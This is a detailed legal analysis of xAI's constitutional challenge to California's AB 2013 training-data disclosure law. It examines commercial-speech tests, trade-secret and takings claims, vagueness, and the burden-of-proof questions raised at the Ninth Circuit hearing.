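In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit held that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to compel even an accurate statement. The case concerned a Vermont law that required labels on dairy products from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows. Vermont defended the law by citing its citizens' wish to know, and did not claim that the hormone was dangerous. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against the law.

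Judge Pierre Leval dissented. He thought "curiosity" was an unfair word for the worries Vermonters had expressed to their legislature about their health, the cows and the survival of small farms. Five years later, when the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's mercury labels, it limited *Amestoy* to laws justified only by curiosity.

xAI finds an earlier source for the rule in *Riley*, where the Supreme Court called North Carolina's interest in informing donors "not as weighty as the State asserts". The comparison has limits. *Riley* concerned fully protected speech, and the Court pointed out that North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file with it. California has no such file on Grok's training data.

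The Ninth Circuit also accepted the curiosity rule in *Stolfi*, agreeing that curiosity could not justify Oregon's drug-price reports. But it held that reducing the gap between what sellers and buyers know was a substantial interest. xAI argued in its March brief that the court had not explained how this interest differs from curiosity, probably because the two are the same. The company says that if informing customers is reason enough, every disclosure law justifies itself. It quotes Kavanaugh's warning in the meat-labelling case that such a "circular formulation" would make the test meaningless.

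Training data affects how a model behaves, whereas on the evidence the Second Circuit had, the hormone label gave shoppers no information about the milk's taste or its effect on them. *Stolfi* does not include this distinction explicitly. A model that has seen little Vietnamese text will probably write worse Vietnamese, and one whose data stops in 2024 will not know about a law passed in 2025 unless it can look it up. Someone who wants these facts before choosing a model is trying to find out how well it will work.

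This defence is stronger for some topics than for others. The types of data, the collection period and the use of synthetic data bear on performance. Whether a developer paid for its data is closer to the Vermont case, because a licensed photograph and an unlicensed one have the same effect on a model. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology writes that "creatives care" whether developers compensate artists, and no doubt many do, but a court following *Amestoy* could call that curiosity. A better argument for this topic is that business customers may worry that using a model will expose them to a copyright claim. The group notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have offered to cover some customers' legal costs, so that worry must be fairly common. However, such an offer also makes it less urgent for the customer to know what is in the data.

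### Bernal's finding

xAI told Bernal that it was "far from clear" how its trade secrets could be of any value to consumers. Its complaint, as the National Law Review quotes it, says that people are "far more interested" in how a product performs than in technical details of its datasets. Bernal was not impressed. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful evaluation of xAI's models from information about their training data.

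That is a low bar, because a single such consumer would clear it. Bernal also stopped short of finding that the state's interest is substantial. In the next paragraph he was much more cautious, allowing that the summaries might prove to be of "limited utility" for important decisions. He accepted that curiosity alone is generally insufficient, but thought litigation might also reveal that the state wanted more than "transparency for its own sake". He concluded that this "simply remains to be seen" and left xAI with its "distinct possibility of prevailing".

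xAI's main attack on appeal is that this gets Central Hudson backwards. The state had offered an inadequate reason, the company argues, and Bernal let the law stand on "speculation" that California might someday find a better one during the "litigation process". Part of this is unfair. The sentence in which Bernal used the words "litigation process" was about evidence that might help xAI, and the company's argument, as MLex summarises it, leaves out his view that the summaries had some use.

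But Bernal wrote that litigation "may reveal" interests beyond transparency. When a law has to satisfy Central Hudson, the state must justify it, and a judge's guess about what interests will emerge is not enough. Bernal had quoted that rule a few lines earlier, writing that "the State must establish" that the law meets the test. His reasoning is vulnerable here, although how this burden works when a company asks for a preliminary injunction is a separate dispute.

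Bernal could have avoided the problem by relying on *Stolfi*. If a customer can use a summary to evaluate a model, as he thought, then the summary serves the interest that the Ninth Circuit accepted in that case. The only remaining question would be whether twelve topics were too many. The Ninth Circuit can affirm his decision on that ground even if it disagrees with his reasoning.

### Is there evidence that the summaries help?

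Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites two pieces of research on how little people know about AI systems. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Alexander Wan and colleagues at Stanford, scored large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the comparison is rough because the researchers changed some indicators and added some companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Disclosure was worst in the part of the index that covers training data and computing power.

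The index is good evidence that developers will not voluntarily publish the missing information. It came out in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, so it also shows roughly how much developers disclosed before the law. But the researchers scored companies on what they published and did not test whether the information helped anyone make a better decision. xAI's low score shows that it discloses little about its data, which the company would not dispute.

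The other is a 2026 paper by Alexander Erlei and colleagues on what happens when buyers know less than sellers about an AI system's capabilities. Its title refers to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Erlei and colleagues warn that an AI system can appear highly accurate while having costly hidden defects. This supports disclosure in general, but it does not show that training data is the right thing to disclose, because an independent test of the system might reveal more about its capabilities than a description of its datasets.

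Researchers who filed a brief for California respond that outputs alone cannot reliably reveal some problems, including "domain mismatch" and "synthetic feedback loops", according to MLex. Domain mismatch means that the training data differs from the situations in which people use the model. A synthetic feedback loop can arise when developers train models on the output of other models, so that errors accumulate. Both are hard to detect by trying a few prompts, because the model may do well on everything the customer thinks to ask. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives the example of traffic software trained only on weekday commutes, which would work on weekdays but fail on weekends. The group also uses this example to argue that "bias" in this field is usually a technical fault, not a political opinion.

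In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the public knows about the material only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. AB 2013 would not have given anyone that access, and none of its twelve disclosure topics covers illegal material. It could show people afterwards which other models had used LAION-5B, but only if developers named their datasets, which neither OpenAI nor xAI has done.

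The group's privacy argument has a similar weakness. The group warns that a chatbot can repeat its training data word for word, including an email address or phone number, and says the law helps because developers must disclose whether their data includes personal information. OpenAI and xAI both say that their data may include it. If every large developer gives that answer, as seems likely for models trained on the public internet, it will not help anyone choose between them. The disclosure of data sources is more useful because both companies list their own users as a source, which someone about to discuss a divorce with a chatbot might well want to know.

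Before the appeal began, critics had noticed how little developers were publishing about their training data. On 4 March 2026, the day of Bernal's order, Tech Policy Press ran an article headlined *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites dozens of sources, but none is a study of people using an AB 2013 summary to choose an AI system.

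That gap may not matter much in the Ninth Circuit. In its March brief, xAI complains that the court in *Stolfi* excused Oregon from producing "empirical evidence" that price transparency lowers drug prices and relied on common sense. If common sense was enough there, it should also be enough to establish that some people can use facts about training data. It would help California less if xAI produced evidence that people don't use those facts, which Bernal expressly left the company free to do.

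### Too vague to help, or too detailed to allow?

This lets xAI attack the law whether or not the summaries that developers have posted comply with AB 2013. If they comply, they give customers very little information and hardly advance the state's interest. If they do not, California must want more detail, in which case the law requires more than customers need and may reach what xAI considers its secrets. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company told Bernal that the law was "plainly not narrowly tailored to advance any legitimate interest".

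California's lawyers defend the law partly by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, Popular AI reports. Emphasising how general the summaries can be makes the burden on xAI seem smaller, but it also makes the public benefit seem smaller, which weakens the state's case that the public's interest justifies the law.

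For most of the twelve topics, a summary can be useful without being intrusive, contrary to what the objection assumes. One short sentence, "Our data includes conversations with our users," may state the most useful fact in either posting. The date on which collection stopped, or a statement that a model learned partly from other models' output, would also be brief and useful. A competitor would gain little from any of these.

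A developer could also say much more than OpenAI or xAI has said without giving a rival anything to copy. It could state which languages make up most of its text, whether it licensed any news archives or scientific journals, and whether it used well-known public datasets. xAI disputes this in its reply brief, arguing that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That may be true of a source nobody else has thought of, but it is hard to believe of one as well known as Wikipedia.

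The objection is strongest for the number of data points. xAI's answer, "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens, is so broad that it would help almost nobody choose a model. A precise figure would interest competitors more than customers, since few customers would know whether twelve trillion tokens was better than nine. If a court applied Central Hudson to each disclosure topic separately, California might struggle to defend this one.

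The attorney general could remove much of the uncertainty by saying how much detail the law requires. If he accepted postings like xAI's, he would weaken the state's claim that the law informs the public. If he asked developers to name their major datasets, the law would look more useful, but xAI would have a more concrete burden to challenge.

### What a hospital or an illustrator could learn

Bernal's own example concerned medical data. Suppose a hospital is choosing between Grok and ChatGPT to answer patients' questions on its website. The table shows what the hospital could learn from the existing postings, and from a more detailed posting that was still high-level.

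| The hospital's question | OpenAI's and xAI's postings | A fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on medical literature? | Neither names a medical source | Could say so, and name the main collections |
| How recent is its medical knowledge? | xAI dates the start of each model's training; OpenAI gives one period for all its systems | Could give a collection period for each model |
| Did it train on users' conversations? | Both list users as a source | Could say which products the conversations came from |
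| Does the medical data cover children as well as adults? | No answer | Could say in general terms, if the developer knows |
| How often will it be wrong about our patients? | No answer | No answer |

xAI has a point about performance, because only testing can answer the last question, the one the hospital cares about most. But the hospital could use a fuller summary to decide what to test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a diagnostic model that was trained only on patients above a certain age and misses life-threatening symptoms in younger ones. A hospital that knew about this gap would test the model on children's cases first, while it might otherwise test a typical week's patients, most of them elderly, and conclude that the model works well.

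The hospital could not learn from any summary whether a developer will keep its patients' questions out of future training, because that depends on the contract and federal health-privacy law. A large hospital can also insist on answers about the training data before signing, which an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot do.

AB 2013 also leaves out some of the systems for which a hospital would most want this information. Developers don't have to post it for a diagnostic tool available only to the hospital's medical staff, so the law may not cover several of the medical examples in the supporters' brief.

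An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings would learn less. Popular AI notes that a summary may give her a dataset's source and a collection period to check. If the summary named a public dataset she could search, she might find the drawing. But xAI's posting says that the company used public internet data, which could include almost anything she has put online. The copyright disclosure wouldn't help her either, because a developer can truthfully say that its data includes protected work without saying whose.

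She might get further by suing, since a court can order a company to produce records it would never publish, but even that can be slow. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a federal judge in a copyright case doubted Meta's claim to have identified all the magazines it used for training. Meta had listed nine issues over 17 years, and the judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me".

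The illustrator's position also differs from the hospital's because she may not intend to use Grok and wants the information to protect her work. Her interest can still be legitimate, since Central Hudson does not require every interest to be a customer's. The Ninth Circuit, for example, counted lower emissions in favour of California's climate law. But the state itself would have to assert her interest and explain how the posting does much to protect her work if she cannot learn from it whether Grok was trained on her drawing.

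## Does the trade-secret claim strengthen the free-speech case?

xAI's reason for not telling the hospital or the illustrator more is that fuller answers would reveal trade secrets. It makes this a constitutional objection of its own, under the Fifth Amendment, and also relies on it when arguing about speech. The First Amendment can protect a company's choice to withhold a fact whether or not the fact is secret, so the speech claim does not depend on secrecy. But secrecy may affect how heavy a burden AB 2013 imposes and whether California could have required less.

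### What xAI says is secret

Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others do not know it. In its January motion, xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and the methods it uses to clean and refine them, are trade secrets.

xAI uses legal data to illustrate why sources matter. Many developers might collect rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also used less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office, might build a better legal model. xAI says that if it revealed its sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire" the ones they lacked. This argument does not require all the sources to be secret, because courts have held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

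The other two claims are similar. A rival that knew the size of xAI's datasets could look for gaps in its own, and one that knew how xAI cleaned its data could infer what xAI thinks improves a model.

xAI describes its precautions in some detail. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project needs them, and the company simulates security breaches to test its defences. It also points out that courts have issued protective orders, which limit who may see sensitive evidence, for AI training data in cases such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Those orders are less helpful than xAI suggests. A judge who restricts access to a developer's training data during a lawsuit has not decided that a general description of it would also be a secret.

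AB 2013 also requires less than xAI's list of secrets implies. It does not expressly require developers to disclose their cleaning methods, only whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose, and it lets them give the number of data points in general ranges. The dispute over data sources is more serious. The requirement to describe how datasets further a system's purpose could also be a problem. xAI says it cannot tell whether it must reveal how it values individual datasets, which a rival would want to know, or may simply say that the data makes its models more effective.

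### Why Bernal was unpersuaded

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he found no reason to think that xAI's were. According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and argued that the differences were competitively important. However, it did not allege that its datasets were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

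xAI's motion has much the same weakness. One of its main sentences on the subject begins "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not", without identifying any such dataset. The Justia example is about what "some" developers may do.

xAI could have described a few distinctive datasets to Bernal and the state's lawyers without telling OpenAI. Naming a source in a public filing to prove that it is secret would give it away, but courts can let a company file such details under seal, and the protective orders that xAI cites serve a similar purpose. xAI may still do this, because Bernal's ruling, as quoted by Nathan and colleagues, addressed "the Complaint as pled" and came at an early stage of the case.

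### The separate takings claim

Bernal made these findings while considering xAI's claim under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues that publishing a trade secret destroys it, and that California offers nothing in return.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto, a pesticide manufacturer, objected to the disclosure of data it had given to federal regulators. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing them can be a taking if the owner had a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Monsanto had that expectation for data it submitted while federal law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure.

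LawAI, a research institute, points out that applying AB 2013 to models released before its enactment could strengthen xAI's claim. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before the bill was introduced in January 2024. The argument is weaker for data collected later for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about ten months after Newsom signed the act.

Bernal's findings on trade secrets leave xAI with less evidence for its speech claim, but they do not settle it, because that claim is about whether California can make xAI speak at all. The takings claim is about whether the state must pay xAI for its property. If California paid for the secrets, or if xAI had none, the takings claim would fail and the speech claim would remain. A disclosure could also satisfy the First Amendment and still require compensation.

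### Secrecy as a reason for silence

xAI's wish to protect trade secrets explains why it objects to disclosing information about its training data, but it adds little to the First Amendment argument. The Supreme Court's decisions on compelled statements of fact do not require a speaker to have a good reason for staying silent.

It may even hurt xAI when a court decides whether the summaries are commercial speech, because guarding a competitive advantage is a business interest.

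The trade-secret claim is also in tension with xAI's argument that customers would learn nothing useful. xAI says in its motion that models are "only as good as their training", which in turn is only as good as the data. If an unusual source makes a model better at legal questions, a lawyer choosing a model would want to know about it for much the same reason a rival would. xAI answers that competitors have the expertise to use the information and customers mostly do not. That is probably true of a technical inventory, but it is much less convincing for a sentence saying that a model was trained on court filings.

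### Secrecy as an undue burden

Zauderer bars unduly burdensome disclosure requirements because they can chill protected speech. Unlike San Francisco's soda warning, which would have taken up part of each ad, a page on xAI's website does not displace anything else the company wants to say.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that xAI calls the burden "onerous and economically devastating" in its complaint without explaining what the burden is or how it would chill speech. The Knight Institute argues that the law does not appear to impose an undue burden on xAI's speech. On this view, losing a trade secret may cost xAI a lot of money, but it does not stop the company from speaking.

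Legal Advocates is less persuasive when it notes that investors recently valued xAI at $250 billion and that the company has not "shuttered its doors" since posting its disclosure. xAI says the posting contains no secrets, so the company's survival doesn't show how much a fuller disclosure would harm it.

A broader idea of burden would suit xAI better. The group quotes a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision about cigarette warnings, in which the court considered whether a burden was "excessive or disproportionate to the benefits gained". xAI could then argue that the harm of destroying a valuable secret outweighs the benefit of information that few customers use. But a court would need some idea of what the secret was worth, and xAI would run into the same problem it had with Bernal, because it is hard to weigh the loss of a dataset that nobody has described.

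### Secrecy as a sign of poor tailoring

The trade-secret claim probably helps xAI most under Central Hudson, which forbids requirements more extensive than necessary. xAI can point out that AB 2013 has no procedure for marking information as confidential, while Oregon's drug-pricing law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld, gives trade secrets at least some protection from publication.

California needs only a reasonable fit, and it can argue that the law needs no express trade-secret exemption because a "high-level" summary should never reveal secrets. An express exemption without any review would also let developers leave out whatever they liked, since they post their own summaries. Oregon's manufacturers send their reports to an agency, which can check a claim of secrecy before publishing. But the argument from "high-level" works only if California is willing to interpret the phrase as excluding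 trade secrets.

xAI has two other arguments about fit. The act covers every model released since 2022, including ones that people no longer use regularly. That is a fair point against requiring much work on the early versions of Grok, since few customers are deciding whether to use them.

xAI also says California must recognise that the information is valuable, because it exempted systems used for security, aircraft and national defence. This does not follow. A legislature might worry about what a hostile government could learn from a description of military data without thinking that the same kind of description would help one chatbot company copy another.

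### Both sides depend on an undefined phrase

xAI's argument that even a partial account of its sources could guide rivals, and California's answer that a high-level summary need not reveal any secret, could both be right. It depends on how much detail the summary contains.

xAI's own posting makes its position hard to maintain in full. According to Goodwin, the complaint says that revealing sources "beyond the Internet writ large" would appropriate the company's trade secrets. Yet the posting also lists users and contractors as sources, and xAI says that it gave nothing away. So some partial accounts of its sources are harmless, even by its own reckoning. The remaining claim is that a more specific account, naming a data seller or an unusual website, would do damage. That may well be true of some sources, but xAI has not given the courts an example to test.

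California also has a problem, because Bonta has not said that xAI's posting is detailed enough. Bernal asked the state for a further filing after the February hearing. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that xAI complained in early March that the state had not properly told the court and the company whether it planned any enforcement. The state had declined to rule out action against xAI, and Bernal treated that as evidence of a credible threat when he found that the company could sue.

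Approving such a general posting would weaken the state's case that the law informs the public. But Bonta cannot easily assure a court that the burden is slight while leaving open the possibility of demanding much more. A judge assessing the burden has to guess whether California wants a few hundred words, which would take little work and reveal no apparent secrets, or a catalogue of every dataset since Grok 1, which could take months and might include what xAI is trying to protect.

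### The separate vagueness claim

The same uncertainty supports xAI's claim under the Due Process Clause. A law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not be so lacking in standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI argues that courts must apply these rules especially strictly when a law affects speech. xAI could win this claim without having any trade secrets, because a company is entitled to know what it must disclose even if the information is worthless to its competitors.

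xAI says that it does not know what counts as a "dataset", in addition to its objection to "high-level". The word might mean each collection it retrieves from a website, or the public internet as a whole. The act also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger group. The company argues that developers who are unsure what the act requires may disclose more than they have to, just to be safe. That would burden free speech as well as being unfair, since companies would be publishing information, some of it possibly secret, that the act did not clearly require them to publish.

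Bernal thought the claim premature. In the order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that a precise list of topics follows it. He added that a list can be clear enough without being complete, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. The last point is a little hasty, because someone can use the word comfortably and still not know whether the internet counts as one dataset or several million. Bernal also wanted more evidence about how legislators intended to distinguish training from development and how the industry uses the terms.

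The judge also declined to decide whether a developer must document systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. He wrote that xAI was making only an as-applied challenge, but xAI's motion also attacks the act as vague on its face, so he may have read the claim too narrowly.

In *Zauderer*, Justice White warned about harsh punishment under an unclear disclosure rule. xAI's vagueness claim would therefore be much stronger if Bonta sought penalties for an overly short summary without first explaining what was missing.

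## What did the judges ask, and must xAI show that the disclosure is unreasonable?

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal in Pasadena on 18 November 2026, for about 46 minutes. Many appeals get less time, such as one about excessive force by police that is listed for 10 minutes a side in the court's *Calendar for Richard H. Chambers US Court of Appeals, Pasadena* (2026), which covers a week in May.

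The judges were Johnnie Rawlinson, Danielle Forrest and a Judge Smith, who could be either Milan D. Smith Jr. or N.R. Smith. It would be useful to know which, because Milan Smith wrote the opinion in *X Corp.*, the hate-speech reporting decision that xAI compares to its own case.

xAI's lawyers come from Clement & Murphy, a Virginia firm that often argues in the Supreme Court. For Judge Bernal's hearing in February, the US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) listed Erin Murphy first among them, and Joseph Meeker and Kristin Liska for the state. By November the dispute was familiar: xAI wanted strict scrutiny, and California wanted a lighter test.

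### What Rawlinson and Forrest asked

Rawlinson asked whether it is reasonable for a government to want citizens to know what goes into AI models. She also reportedly thought that xAI must show the state's request is unreasonable.

The question seems to favor California, since almost anyone would answer yes. But a judge might also ask it to make xAI explain why a reasonable wish is not enough. xAI can answer that the First Amendment usually requires more than that before a state can make someone speak. Even under the more lenient tests, consumer curiosity alone cannot justify a required disclosure, and that rule may apply when a government merely wants people to know something.

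Rawlinson's reported view about xAI's burden matters more because it concerns a question of law. If the panel adopted it, xAI would lose any point on which the evidence was weak.

Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand this information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. She may have been asking what else the Constitution would let California require from a company that sells something, if it can require this. xAI raises this objection in its briefs. Or she may have been asking about AB 2013 itself, whose twelve topics are only a minimum, so a developer that covers all twelve still cannot be certain that it has disclosed enough.

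California could draw an answer to the constitutional question from its brief. MLex quotes the state as saying that the information will help consumers decide whether to use a model "relative to other options on the market". On that view, the state could compel disclosure of facts that help someone choose between products, but not of a developer's opinions or facts irrelevant to that choice. The question about the statute is harder for the state, because the statute's only limit on the detail required is the undefined phrase "high-level".

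Judges who ask about a theory's limits may doubt the whole theory, or they may have more or less decided to accept it and want limiting language for the opinion, so that other states don't read the ruling as permission to demand anything. Forrest's question is consistent with either.

Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably show how they will rule. Judges often press hardest on the side they expect to favour, because they will have to defend its argument in writing, and a panel can decide a case on a point that nobody raised at the hearing. A lawyer's answer can still matter a great deal. In *NIFLA*, California's lawyer conceded at the Supreme Court that an unlicensed pregnancy centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to add the state's 29-word notice. Justice Thomas used the concession in his opinion as an example of an undue burden.

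### The ordinary rule, and the rule for speech

The obvious source of Rawlinson's view is *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which the Supreme Court called a preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right". The party seeking one must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. xAI is seeking one, so it seems natural that xAI should have to prove its case.

But a party can show that it is likely to win without proving every issue in the case. What it must show depends on who has the burden of proof on each issue at trial, as the Supreme Court explained in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006).

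O Centro was the American branch of a Brazilian church whose members drink hoasca, a sacramental tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law bans. After customs inspectors intercepted a shipment and the government threatened prosecution, the church sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which lets the federal government substantially burden a religious practice only if doing so is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. The government said that the tea was dangerous to those who drank it and might be diverted to recreational use. The trial judge heard experts on both points and found the evidence about evenly balanced.

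The government accepted that it would have to prove its compelling interest at trial, but argued that at the preliminary stage the church should have to disprove that interest, and so should lose if the evidence was tied. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this because "the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage track the burdens at trial". The government would lose at trial if the evidence was tied, so a judge who finds a tie at the preliminary stage should conclude that the church is likely to win.

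*O Centro* was about religion, but Roberts took the rule from a speech case, *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to expose minors to certain sexual material. The challengers said that filtering software on home computers would restrict less speech. The Supreme Court kept a preliminary injunction in place because the government, not the challengers, had the burden of proof, and it had not shown that filters would work less well than the law.

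The Ninth Circuit applies the same idea to speech in two steps. The challenger must first make a "colorable" claim that a law infringes or threatens to infringe its freedom of speech. A claim is colorable if it has enough substance to take seriously. The burden then shifts to the government to justify the law. The court used this rule in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (*CERT*, 2022), the decision about acrylamide warnings.

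California lists acrylamide as a carcinogen, largely based on animal studies. It forms in foods such as fried potatoes and roasted coffee, so Proposition 65 required sellers to warn customers. Dietary studies had not established that acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. A trial judge granted a business group a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the warning. The Council, a private organisation that brings such lawsuits, appealed and lost. The Ninth Circuit analysed the warning under *Zauderer* and still expected its defenders to show that it was factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which they had not done on the evidence before the trial judge.

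xAI can easily meet the first step. AB 2013 orders it to publish statements that it would prefer not to make, and Bernal himself saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win. After that, on the reasoning in *CERT*, California has to justify the law.

The full Ninth Circuit's soda decision is even closer to xAI's situation because it too was an appeal from a trial judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction. The majority assessed the warning under *Zauderer* and ordered relief because San Francisco had not justified requiring it to cover 20% of an advertisement. The drinks companies did not have to prove that this size was unreasonable. A three-judge panel must follow that decision, so Rawlinson's view, taken literally, conflicts with binding precedent.

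### Kinder readings of Rawlinson's view

A remark from the bench is rarely as careful as an opinion, and Rawlinson may have meant something narrower.

As the appellant, xAI must persuade the Ninth Circuit that Bernal was wrong. Appeals courts review the refusal of an injunction for "abuse of discretion", which gives the trial judge some latitude. That latitude does not cover legal errors, such as putting the burden of proof on the wrong party.

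xAI also has the burden on its other two claims. To show that California is taking its property, it must show that it has property to take, and so far it has not identified a trade secret. To show that the act is too vague, it must explain what a developer cannot understand. Bernal rejected the vagueness claim partly because he thought the record "insufficiently developed". That is a sound reason when the party with the thin record is the one that has to prove the point. It is less sound as a reason to reject the speech claim.

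Rawlinson's view would be closer to correct in a facial challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that someone who challenges a speech law in all its applications must show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. xAI avoided that heavy burden by bringing its free-speech claim as applied to itself, so it does not have to show that AB 2013 would be unreasonable for other companies, such as a small one that trains a recipe generator on old cookbooks.

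Rawlinson may instead have been thinking of "rational basis" review, the standard for ordinary economic laws that do not touch speech or another fundamental right. Under that standard, the challenger does have to prove that the law is unreasonable, which is very hard. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television rules, the Supreme Court said that challengers must "negative every conceivable basis which might support" the law. The government needs no evidence, and a law can be upheld for a reason the legislature never considered.

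This would best explain the remark, because California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology both call the test they want "rational basis," which can mislead a judge about who has to prove what.

### Who must prove what under each test

#### Strict scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove its case with strong evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the studies, which found correlations, were too weak to show that the games cause children to act aggressively. He wrote that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

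If the panel decided that the training-data summaries are not commercial speech, California would need to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would do so. Requiring xAI to show that the law is unreasonable would then be plainly wrong, because even an entirely reasonable law can fail this test, as the video-game law arguably did.

#### Central Hudson

The government also carries the burden under Central Hudson. In *Edenfield*, the case about Florida's accountants, the Supreme Court said that a state cannot meet that burden with "mere speculation or conjecture". According to MLex, xAI argued in its opening brief that Bernal relied on speculation about what California might someday prove. xAI was presumably appealing to this rule.

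Under *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, the *Central Hudson* test also requires a reasonable fit between a regulation and its purpose, and the state must "affirmatively establish" that fit. So even if Rawlinson was thinking of *Central Hudson* when she asked what was reasonable, California would have to show that the disclosure requirement reasonably fits its purpose.

The state's burden in a disclosure case is lighter than it sounds, because common sense can take the place of studies, as it did in *Stolfi*. Common sense probably establishes that facts about training data would help some customers. It less easily establishes that requiring disclosure on the twelve topics for every model released since 2022 is no more extensive than necessary.

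#### Zauderer

Rawlinson's question fits the *Zauderer* test best. If the interest in informing people is substantial, asking whether it is reasonable to require a summary is close to asking whether the summary is reasonably related to that interest. Her reported view about the burden of proof does not fit the test, and *NIFLA* is the clearest authority against that view. In that case, Justice Thomas left open whether *Zauderer* applied, but wrote that California "has the burden to prove" that its notice for unlicensed centres was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

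He drew the point from *Ibanez* (1994), in which Florida reprimanded a lawyer for truthfully advertising that she was also an accountant and a financial planner. The state argued that she should at least have added a long disclaimer. The Supreme Court found that Florida had not backed up its fear that the public would be misled, and said the disclaimer would not have fit on a business card.

Some courts require very little proof under *Zauderer*. When the D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, it wrote that "evidentiary parsing is hardly necessary" if the goal is to tell consumers about a particular trait of a product. No expert needs to confirm that a label saying where a cow was born will inform shoppers of that fact. But the court also required an adequate reason for informing them. So the government still has to justify the disclosure, though it can often do so by pointing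 to the text of the law.

The table compares the three tests with ordinary rational-basis review, which courts do not normally apply to compelled speech. The last column gives the result if the evidence on a disputed fact is evenly balanced.

| Standard | Who has the burden | What that side must show | If the evidence is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rational basis | xAI | No conceivable legitimate reason supports the law | California wins the point |
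| Zauderer | California | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and about the product; it is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | xAI wins the point |
| Central Hudson | California | The law directly advances a substantial interest and fits it reasonably well | xAI wins the point |
| Strict scrutiny | California | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI wins the point |

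Even people who favour a relaxed test tend to phrase the question as Rawlinson did. The Knight Institute says that, under the standard it proposes, "xAI has not shown" that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment. That wording may simply mean that xAI should lose, but it could also lead a court to treat a gap in the state's evidence as a gap in xAI's.

### What Bernal did with the burden

Bernal's order puts the burden on xAI at some points and on the state at another. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he first wrote that xAI "failed to carry its burden" of showing that AB 2013 probably regulates non-commercial speech. He then wrote that "the State must establish" that its law passes the Central Hudson test. Finally, he concluded that xAI had not shown a likelihood of success because the information before him was "insufficient to come to such a conclusion at this stage".

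The first of these is debatable, because a state that wants a lighter test than strict scrutiny should arguably have to show that it qualifies. But it probably did little harm, because the classification depends mostly on the statute's text and on precedents such as *Stolfi*, which judges can read for themselves, and seldom on a disputed fact.

Bernal's conclusion is harder to defend. If the state must establish that the law passes *Central Hudson* and the information is insufficient, the state has not met its burden, which under *O Centro* should count in xAI's favour. Bernal instead left the usefulness of the summaries and the reach of the act for later evidence. He did not say who would have to supply that evidence, but he seems to have expected it from xAI, since he ruled against the company for lack of it. That would place the burden on the challenger on the question of fit, as the government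 unsuccessfully sought in *O Centro*.

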